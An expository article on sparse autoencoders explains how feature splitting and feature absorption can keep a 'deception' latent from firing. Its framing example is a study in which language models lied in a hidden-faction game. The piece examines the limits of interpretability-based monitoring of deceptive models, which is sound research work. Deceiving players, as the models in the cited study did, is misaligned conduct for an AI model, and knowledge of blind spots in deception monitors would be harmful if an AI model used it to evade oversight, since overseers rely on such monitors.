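# Feature absorption and feature splitting as explanations of a sparse autoencoder feature that fails to fire

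## What it means for a sparse autoencoder feature to fail to fire

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game of hidden factions, and the models lied about their faction. In one of those models, Google's Gemma 2, a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "deception and betrayal" did not fire on most of the lies the team checked.

The deception unit belongs to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many parts so that people can inspect them one at a time. The unit may fail to fire because the model does not represent what it is doing as deception, in which case the hypothesis that it had a deceptive goal was wrong, or because of a fault in the SAE. In *feature splitting*, several narrower units divide up a concept that a single unit might have covered. In *feature absorption*, a more specific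 unit takes over the general unit's role on some inputs, and the general unit stays at zero there. Whether either one justifies keeping a hypothesis about a model's goals depends on how the units arise and how people name them.

### Activations, directions and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use as input. Most of these numbers do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

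Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that these directions are only nearly at right angles to each other, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping concept that is active at the same time (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once.

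An SAE tries to undo the sum. Researchers train it on the activation vectors of a finished model, usually from one layer, and leave the model itself alone. Given an activation vector $a$, the encoder computes a new and much longer vector $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the original from it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a *latent*. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The SAE takes the dot product of $a$ with that direction, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which in the simplest case sets negative numbers to zero. If the result is above zero, the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the latent's decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, scaled by the size of the result. The two equations don't require a latent's encoder and decoder directions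 to match, and absorption depends on their being able to differ.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues multiply each $f_i$ by the length of its decoder direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activities tiny and the decoder directions long.

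There are other ways to keep the code sparse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly penalizes the number of latents that fire and gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its activity counts as zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ most active latents on every token and sets the rest to zero. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which had between one million and 34 million latents, fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

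Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. The loss contains no term for human concepts, so a latent that lines up with something a person would name is a welcome by-product. A latent can also output zero even when the activation vector has a positive component along its encoder direction. That component may be too small to reach the threshold or, in a TopK SAE, $k$ other latents may have higher pre-activations.

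### Latents, features and labels

Much of the literature uses one word for two things. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, call the concepts that a network represents "features", and a page later call the units of their SAE "features" as well. For questions about silence the difference is crucial. A *feature* is a concept that the model represents. A latent is a part of a separate network, and it may or may not track a feature. Shi and colleagues put the relation well when they treat recovered latents as estimates of features that nobody knows in advance. (A "deception feature", in ordinary usage, is a latent with a deception label. The phrases "feature splitting" and "feature absorption" also come out of this looser usage.)

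Training produces latents with numbers but no names. To name one, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common; Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. With thousands or millions of latents to name, researchers have to use a language model for this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers collect texts on which the latent fires, ask a language model to describe them, then check whether a second language model can use the description to predict where the latent fires on new text. The label "deception and betrayal" in the game experiment was also generated automatically.

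How much does such a label tell us? *Precision* is the share of inputs on which a latent fires that really do contain the concept. *Recall* is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the latent fires. (Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity.) Take an invented collection of 100,000 passages, 1,000 of which contain deception, and two latents that both carry the label "deception":

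| | Deceptive passages on which it fires | Other passages on which it fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 950 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| Latent B | 190 | 10 | 95% | 19% |

Someone who looks at the twenty strongest examples for each latent will most likely see only deceptive passages and give both latents the same name. A longer list would not reveal the 810 deceptive passages that latent B misses, because it would contain only passages on which B fires. Yet anyone who concludes that a passage is not deceptive because a latent didn't fire is relying on that latent's recall.

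Top examples are an incomplete guide even to precision, because they come from the strong end of the range. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which an Arabic-script latent in a one-layer model fired strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fired. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" latent usually fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

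Recall has had less attention than precision, partly because it is harder to measure. Counting the misses requires knowing which inputs contain the concept, which is easy for Arabic script but hard for deception. Bricken and colleagues chose concepts they could define by their characters, and checked both precision and recall. Templeton and colleagues studied more abstract concepts. They set out to show that the concept is present when the latent fires and that changing the latent's activity changes the model's behavior. Neither test counts the inputs where the concept is present but the latent does not fire.

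Tian and colleagues found a way to estimate some of them. For each latent, they took 15 texts on which it fires, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the latent fire. They tested 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, from a million-latent SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain these failures. When people judged a sample of the texts that had failed to make a latent fire, they rated 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for real examples included as a check.

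Eighty-two out of 1,347 is about 6%, which is not alarming but probably understates the problem. The team had to drop about four fifths of the latents it sampled because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was cut short. The new texts also imitated each latent's own examples. If the label is broader than those examples (and "deception" is very broad), recall for the labelled concept can be much worse than this test shows.

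The gaps can also follow a pattern. In a sample of Arabic text, the Arabic-script latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", and another Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those five. The SAE as a whole still represented all of the Arabic, but someone watching only the main latent would have concluded that the Arabic had stopped at each gap.

### Probes, ablation, and parents and children

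To find a latent's misses, researchers need another way to tell that the concept is present in the activations. They usually train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier, on the model's raw activations with labelled examples of the concept. Shi and colleagues note that a probe tests for a property someone named beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its directions from unlabelled data. If the probe detects the concept but the latent does not fire, the activations contained information that the latent missed. This does not prove that the model uses that information.

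A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents of the SAE. Comparing how well the probe performs with one latent and with two or more shows whether a concept is spread across several latents.

*Ablation* tests whether a latent affects the model's output. The researcher sets the latent to zero, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change. Ablating a latent that did not fire changes nothing, because it is already zero, so the useful latents to ablate are the ones that fired in its place.

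Finally, one feature may always be present when another is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the first the *parent* and the second the *child*. In their standard example, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child, because the word "short" starts with S but so do many other words.

Chanin and colleagues also measured how precision and recall vary with sparsity, using latents that appear to track a word's first letter. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. So the settings that give the cleanest-looking examples may also be the ones where a latent's failure to fire is the weakest evidence that the property it tracks is absent.

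### The inference from silence

Suppose someone holds the goal hypothesis that a model has the goal of deceiving the other players. By itself this implies nothing about any latent. It predicts that the "deception" latent will fire on a given input only with the help of five further premises:

1. The goal is active on this input.
2. The model represents it at the layer and token where the SAE takes its reading.
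3. The SAE's dictionary, its whole set of latents, contains a latent for it.
4. The label is right, so that the latent called "deception" is that latent.
5. The latent fires whenever the concept is present.

If the hypothesis and all five premises are true, the latent fires. If it does not fire, at least one of the six is false, but the silence alone does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem for experiments in general. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. In practice the premises are not independent, and some can be checked directly, but the figure gives a rough sense of how unreliable it is to reject the hypothesis because a single latent is silent.

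There are practical reasons to doubt each of the five premises. Premise 1 is perhaps the easiest to grant in the game, where the transcript contains the lie, but it is much less certain when a model behaves well and the goal is supposed to be dormant. Premise 2 depends on the choice of layer and token. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on one layer, halfway through the model. Chanin and colleagues report that by layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has already moved information about a word's first letter from the word itself to the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

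Premise 3 fails more often than you might expect from the size of these dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues say that their set is incomplete. Their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. On premise 4, the same team warned against reading much into the existence of a deception latent, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that fires on stories of betrayal could reasonably be named "deception" yet have no connection with the model's own lies. The misses that Tian and colleagues counted are relevant to premise 5.

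Splitting mainly undermines premises 3 and 4. If the SAE has divided deception among, say, latents for fraud, bluffing in games and broken promises, it has no single latent for deception in general, and the latent labeled "deception" may track only one of these kinds. Absorption undermines premise 5. In this case the SAE has a latent for the general concept, and the label fits nearly everything on which the latent fires, but the latent does not fire on particular inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

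## How one concept splits into several latents

The name "feature splitting" dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer model. The smallest had 512 latents, one of which fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and one with 16,384 had many more.

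The split was discovered after close study of one of the three base64 latents showed that it failed to fire on some base64 strings. Of the three, one seemed to respond more to letters and another to digits. The third was harder to interpret. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and the examples that activated it most strongly contained base64 that decodes to readable text, unlike those for the other two. Together, the three seemed to fire on everything that had activated the single base64 latent in the smallest SAE.

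The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a digit token, and the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does. Similarly, the 512-latent SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator". The largest of the three SAEs had a narrower latent for "the" in machine-learning text, which favored "dataset" and "classifier". Narrow latents can therefore reflect distinctions that the model itself makes.

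Bricken and colleagues conjectured from this that an SAE of unlimited size would find an idealized set of features, and that smaller SAEs give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the exact size of an SAE would not matter much, but later results count against the conjecture.

### Why narrow latents cost less

Suppose every activation vector containing some concept is the sum of a general direction $g$, which all the concept's subtypes share, and a direction $s_i$ for the particular subtype. For simplicity, let $g$ and $s_i$ be orthogonal unit vectors. A small SAE may have only one latent for the concept. Training gives that latent roughly the direction $g$, leaving $s_i$ in the reconstruction error.

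A larger SAE can rebuild the whole vector in two ways. It can use a general latent and a specific one, each firing with strength 1, for a total activity of 2. Or it can use a single dedicated latent whose decoder direction points along $g + s_i$. This latent rebuilds exactly the same vector by firing with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the L1 penalty on that input is about 30% lower. The saving does not depend on the right angle, because

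$$\|g + s_i\| \le \|g\| + \|s_i\|$$

with equality only when the two directions coincide. Dedicated latents don't take up more of the dictionary either. For a concept with ten subtypes, a general latent plus ten specific ones makes eleven latents, whereas ten dedicated latents do the same job. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the incentive is much the same, since a dedicated latent occupies one of the $k$ places where the pair would occupy two.

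So once there are enough latents to cover the subtypes one by one, the loss gives no reason to keep a latent for the concept in general. (Even a dictionary that starts with both kinds will not stably keep a general latent and a specific one firing together, which is where absorption comes in.)

This can happen even when the concepts are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe any colored shape, with two firing at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires at a time and no latent represents blue alone. Training favors the nine-latent code because it is sparser, although it contains no more information than the six-latent code.

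### Whether splitting ever stops

The penalty argument also applies to subtypes that a person would not recognize. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation vector, a new latent pointing along their combined contribution could replace both on that vector, with the same accuracy and less total activity.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that if the dictionary is wide enough, one of the best possible solutions has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer latents are often enough, because data points on the same ray outward from the decoder's bias vector can share a latent that fires more strongly for points further out. Points very close to the bias need no latent at all. Dorrell checked this by training a 30-latent dictionary on data arranged as a flat cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm.

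The number of distinct rays in the data therefore sets the number of latents at which splitting would end, and it may be unrelated to the number of concepts in the model. The two numbers could easily agree in the cross, but a language model's activation vectors mix many concepts at varying strengths, and probably very few of these vectors share a ray. So it is hard to see how making SAEs larger could reach the idealized set of 2023.

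The result applies to an idealized problem in which every data point gets the best available code. A real SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which restricts which data points a latent can single out. Nobody is near the limit in practice either. Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion activation vectors, and their largest SAE had 131,072 latents. For a researcher who finds that a concept has split, the result suggests only that they cannot expect a larger SAE to put it back together or to arrive at a final list of subtypes.

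### Finding the pieces

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In their first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents whose encoder directions lined up with a linear probe for each letter. In a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents lined up with the probe for "L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L".

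Inspecting latents by eye does not scale to hundreds of SAEs, so the team turned the k-sparse probe into a test for splitting. They first trained a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero, and ranked the latents by weight. Then they trained a new classifier on the top latent alone, another on the top two, and so on up to 15. They scored each one by F1, which combines precision and recall:

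$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

"A is for Absorption" counts a new latent as a piece of the split concept if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped when the second latent was added for "L" but stayed nearly flat for "N", which suggests that a single latent already covered "N" about as well as several could.

The team chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgment, after looking at cases like "L", where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. With this threshold, they found more splitting in SAEs with a lower L0. That fits the penalty argument, since the reduction in penalty from a dedicated latent matters more when the pressure toward sparsity is stronger.

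Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the pieces are still easy to identify, and for some purposes separate latents for "l" and "L" may be more useful than one. That is reasonable for letters, where the labelled data can cover the whole concept, but less so for deception. If the labelled examples include fraud and broken promises but no bluffing, nothing in the data will lead the classifier to give weight to a bluffing latent, and F1 will level off with that latent still missing.

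### No single latent for a concept

If a concept has one latent at one SAE size and several at another, it may have no single correct latent. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure it calls stitching. The paper uses eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked and is called *novel*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented the information and now counts it twice, so the latent is called a *reconstruction latent*. Trying every combination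 would take too much computing, so the paper sorts latents by how closely their decoder directions match any direction in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, where 1 would mean identical directions.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, which has 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589 and the larger SAE's by 0.293. GPT-2 evidently represents something about "make sure" that the smaller SAE mostly loses. This happens because the smaller dictionary had no room for the phrase, not because the concept split, but someone who had only the smaller SAE would see no signal in either case.

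Splitting appears in the reconstruction latents. Replacing latents in the smaller SAE with groups of reconstruction latents that resembled them lowered L0 on average, so the larger SAE represented much the same information with fewer active latents per input. Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE at once, much as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so latents from SAEs of different sizes do not form a simple tree.

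Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the large SAE's 49,152 latents to see what those latents are made of. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them on average to rebuild each direction. It broke down the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check the results, the team gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the pieces of each of 1,000 latents. The model picked the original latent's description out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

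That is good evidence that latents in large SAEs contain simpler concepts, but weaker evidence that they contain nothing else. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and GPT-4o-mini was tested on descriptions it had written itself. The study also covers just two language models and no very large SAEs. Still, its conclusion that no single SAE size gives a complete set of indivisible units seems well supported, and the team advises trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

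The statement "the deception latent did not fire" is incomplete unless the writer specifies the SAE, because a latent called "deception" in an SAE with 16,000 latents may cover a very different range of cases from one with the same name in an SAE with a million. Neither latent is more truly the model's concept of deception.

### Diluted scores

Splitting may also mislead researchers who don't check when a latent fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, judge latents from the weights alone. For one measure, they pass a latent's decoder direction through the weight matrices of the next layer's attention heads and calculate how strongly it would direct attention toward every other latent. If the ten strongest targets receive more than 95% of the total in at least one head, they call the latent a "query specialist".

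On average across layers, 53.82% of the latents for Gemma 2 9B passed this test, but only 9.75% of those for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were twice as wide. Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one of several reasons. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent $k$ with decoder direction $x$, and a wider SAE divides the job between latent $m$, with direction $\alpha x$, and latent $n$, with direction $(1-\alpha)x$. The attention score is proportional to the decoder direction, so for any target $j$

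$$s_{m,j} = \alpha \, s_{k,j}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each of the two latents gets half the score of the original latent. Both may then fall below a fixed threshold, even though together they do exactly what the original did.

This explanation of the gap between the two models is only a hypothesis. The paper does not compare a narrow and a wide SAE on the same model, and it notes that each latent in a wider dictionary also competes with more latents for attention. Another weakness is that the derivation leaves out normalization. The paper's method normalizes each decoder direction before scoring it, which cancels a pure change in length. The derivation also describes two latents that fire together and point the same way, whereas the two "L" latents fire on different tokens.

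Even so, some dilution remains. In the earlier example, the dedicated latent points along $g + s_i$, at 45 degrees to the general direction $g$. After normalization, a score that depends only on $g$ is about 71% of the score a purely general latent would get. Someone who ranks latents by such a score to find the one for deception might see several moderate scores but no high ones, and conclude that the model has no strong representation of deception.

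### Which cases go missing

An invented example shows how splitting affects recall. Suppose an SAE has divided the concept of deception among three latents, and we run it on 1,000 passages that contain deception. One latent fires on 450 passages about fraud, another on 350 about broken promises, and the third on 150 in which someone bluffs in a game. No passage activates more than one latent, and the remaining 50 activate none. None of the latents fires on honest text.

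| Latents watched | Passages detected | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 450 | 45% | 0.62 |
| Fraud, broken promises | 800 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Fraud, broken promises, bluffing | 950 | 95% | 0.97 |

If the fraud latent is labeled "deception", someone who monitors only that latent would miss more than half the cases, even though the SAE as a whole detects 95% of them.

The 0.03 rule works well here, since adding the second and third latents raises F1 by about 0.27 and 0.09. But suppose a further latent covers 30 of the 50 leftover passages, all of them about forged documents. Adding it would raise recall from 95% to 98% and F1 from 0.974 to 0.990. The rule would not count this latent because F1 rises by less than the required 0.03. The rule can therefore exclude a latent that has little effect on the overall score, even if it is the only one that matters for a particular experiment.

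The average recall of 45% is also misleading, because the misses are not spread evenly. The fraud latent catches every case of fraud and not one bluff. Imagine that a model bluffs ten times in a game while a researcher watches this latent under the name "deception". If the latent missed 55% of lies at random, the chance of ten misses in a row would be $0.55^{10}$, or about one in 400, and the researcher would have good grounds for thinking that the model did not represent its statements as deceptive. Under splitting, ten misses are just what one should expect, and another hundred games would give the same result. (Whether a model whose SAE contains only such pieces could have a general goal of deceiving is a separate question.)

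More trials of the same kind therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher would have to measure the latent's recall only on bluffs known to be lies. Recall averaged over mixed examples of deception can be fairly high even when the latent fails to fire on bluffs, the one kind of deception the experiment produces.

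## How a specific latent absorbs a general concept

When an SAE splits a concept completely, no latent for the general concept remains. In absorption, the general latent survives but fails to fire on some examples of the concept. Chanin and colleagues found such a latent in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on words starting with S but not on "short". Their explanation is that an SAE with this gap has a lower loss than one without it, so more data or a better optimizer would not necessarily repair it.

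### The proof, step by step

The proof concerns one parent feature and one child feature. Their directions in the language model's activation space, $f_1$ for the parent and $f_2$ for the child, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activities of the two latents are $z_1$ and $z_2$. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation vector has only three possible values: $f_1$ when the parent occurs alone, $f_1 + f_2$ when both occur, and zero when neither does. The parent occurs alone in a share $p_{10}$ of all inputs, and both occur in a share $p_{11}$.

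Chanin and colleagues then consider a family of SAEs that differ only in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects and reconstructs its own feature, as a researcher would hope. As $\delta$ rises, the parent's encoder subtracts more of the child's direction, so the parent's latent responds less when the child is present. The child's decoder adds the same amount of the parent's direction, which compensates for the parent latent's weaker response.

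When the parent occurs alone, the parent's latent fires with strength 1 and the child's does not fire, because $f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$. The reconstruction is $f_1$, which is exact. When both features occur:

$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

$$z_2 = f_2 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

$$\hat{a} = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The terms with $\delta$ cancel, so this reconstruction is exact too. When neither feature occurs, both latents and the reconstruction are zero. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every value of $\delta$, so minimizing this error does not determine $\delta$.

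That leaves the sparsity penalty. The two latents have a total activity of 1 when the parent occurs alone and $2 - \delta$ when both features occur. Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Raising $\delta$ lowers this loss as long as the child ever occurs, so any positive penalty favors $\delta = 1$.

In the toy model that accompanies the proof, the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$.

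| $\delta$ | Average activity | Parent latent's activity when the child is present | Parent latent's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 80% |

Recall stays at 100% until $\delta$ reaches 1, because a latent that fires at half strength still counts as firing. At $\delta = 1$, the parent's latent fires on 20% of inputs, although the parent is present in 25%. Precision is 100% throughout, and every input the latent misses contains the child.

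The SAE has not lost any information. At $\delta = 1$ the child's latent adds $f_1 + f_2$ to the reconstruction, so the parent's direction is there at full strength on every input where the parent feature is present.

### What the proof leaves out

For simplicity, the proof assumes that the features are exactly at right angles, whereas in superposition they are only nearly so, and that each has a strength of exactly 1 whenever it is present. It also assumes that the SAE has no bias terms and that its other latents reconstruct everything else without interfering.

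The restriction to one family of weights matters more. The proof compares SAEs that differ only in $\delta$, and Chanin and colleagues claim only that training will favor absorption if the SAE learns weights of this form. The proof shows that training favors absorption over the solution without it, but does not show that training favors absorption over every other solution.

The size of the reduction in the penalty also depends on how one measures activity. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the child's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$, which the proof's penalty does not account for. With the correction for decoder length that Templeton and colleagues use, the penalty when both features occur is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. In the toy model, the average penalty then falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, a reduction roughly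 40% smaller than without the correction. The penalty still falls throughout as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion holds.

### Training small autoencoders

To test whether training finds the solution that the algebra favors, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. They gave four features random directions at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

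When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each with a single latent whose encoder and decoder both matched the true direction. The team then made one change, letting the second feature occur only when the first did, still in 5% of inputs overall. The first feature's latent kept its decoder direction, but its encoder changed so that the latent fired only when the first feature was present without the second. The second feature's latent now added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The SAE recovered the other two features, which were still independent, as well as before.

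This is the $\delta = 1$ pattern, which the SAE learned even though its weights were not restricted to the family in the proof. The SAE also had exactly one latent for each feature, so a badly chosen dictionary size did not cause the pattern.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. A batch TopK SAE with $k = 2$ also showed a clear absorption pattern. This kind of SAE keeps the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so $k$ is the average number kept per input rather than a fixed number for each one. The data had twelve features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features independently in 15%.

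A likely reason is that the average input contains $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the two latents allowed. If the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present, the SAE needs only 1.90 latents on average and can represent everything within its limit. With complete absorption, this parent's latent would have a recall of 40%.

### Partial absorption

Features in a language model presumably vary in strength, and an absorbing latent handles this badly. It writes the parent and the child in a fixed proportion, so it cannot follow the parent up and down while the child stays the same. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, the SAE settled on a compromise:

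| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The child's latent writes most of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires weakly to supply the rest. The numbers fit this explanation closely. If the child latent's decoder direction has length 1, then firing at 1.27 to write the child at strength 1 also writes the parent at about 0.78, because $1^2 + 0.78^2 \approx 1.27^2$. The parent's latent must then supply another 0.22 when the parent is at full strength and 0.12 when it is at 0.90. When the parent is at 0.75, nothing more is needed, and its latent stays silent. The total activity in the second row is 1.49, which is still less than the 2 required by two fully separate latents.

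Here, the activation of the parent's latent is a misleading measure of the parent's strength. In the second row the parent is at full strength, but its latent activates at only 0.22, which a researcher could easily mistake for a faint trace of the concept. If the latent had a threshold of, say, 0.3, it would not fire in any of the last three rows.

### When the child sometimes occurs alone

The word "short" always starts with S, but outside spelling and taxonomy, few specific concepts always imply a general one. Chanin and colleagues therefore also tried a child that occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67, while the child's latent fired at 1.05. By the same calculation as before, the child's latent had absorbed about a third of the parent's direction. In the examples the team reports, the parent's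 latent was weaker than it should have been but still fired whenever the parent was present.

Extending the proof by one case helps to explain this. When the child occurs alone, its latent still writes $\delta f_1$, a parent that isn't there, which adds a squared error of $\delta^2$. If this happens on a share $p_{01}$ of inputs, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta$$

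For small $\delta$, the saving is always larger than the error, because the saving grows in proportion to $\delta$ and the error grows with $\delta^2$. A little absorption therefore lowers the loss even in a loose hierarchy. Complete absorption is favored only if $\lambda p_{11}$ is at least $2p_{01}$, which requires a large penalty or a child that rarely occurs without the parent. For independent features like those in the first toy experiment, the child occurs without the parent three times as often as with it, so any beneficial absorption would be tiny.

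The formula gets the direction right but predicts too little absorption. With the penalty weight of 0.00003 reported for the toy model, it predicts far less than a third. Implementations scale the two terms of the loss differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Training may also have stopped before reaching the lowest loss.

For a concept like deception, it is an open question whether the specific features always occur with the general one. A person may regard every bluff as deceptive, but the model might represent some bluffs as ordinary moves in a game, without a general deception direction. If that happens often, these results suggest that the general latent is more likely to fire weakly than to stay silent on the bluffs that do contain the direction.

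### Absorption as a place where training gets stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains absorption as a failure of training. In this theory, gradient descent can get trapped at a partial minimum. At such a point, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, but changing both together might.

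Partial minima provably exist for a wide range of patterns in which a single latent responds to several features. If one latent can respond to all the subtypes of a parent concept, there is provably another possible arrangement in which it responds to all but one and a second latent responds to the one left out. For example, one latent might respond to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, while another responds only to Border Collies.

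The two accounts lead to different predictions about better training. If absorption is a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, a better optimizer should help the SAE avoid it. If Chanin and colleagues are right, it should instead bring $\delta$ closer to 1 and make the gap more complete.

The sparsity account seems better supported. Tang and colleagues' theorem shows that absorbed patterns are possible, but not that training tends to produce them. It also relies on an approximate loss that treats each feature as if it occurred alone, which leaves out the co-occurrence of parent and child. Yet the toy experiments with and without absorption differed only in co-occurrence. Training could still get stuck in practice, and this may account for the unexplained third in the 95% experiment.

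### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell gives a reason to think that even perfect training would not restore the general latent. He examines what any dictionary must look like once no small change can lower its loss, without assuming orthogonal features, fixed feature strengths or a particular family of weights.

The condition he derives links the angle between two latents' decoder directions to what one latent does while the other is off. First rescale each latent's activity $z$ so that silence counts as $-1$ and the average over all the data is 0:

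$$r = \frac{z}{\text{mean}(z)} - 1$$

Across all the inputs on which one latent is off, $r$ for the other latent has a lowest and a highest value. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents' decoder directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within that range. With more than two latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the observed points.

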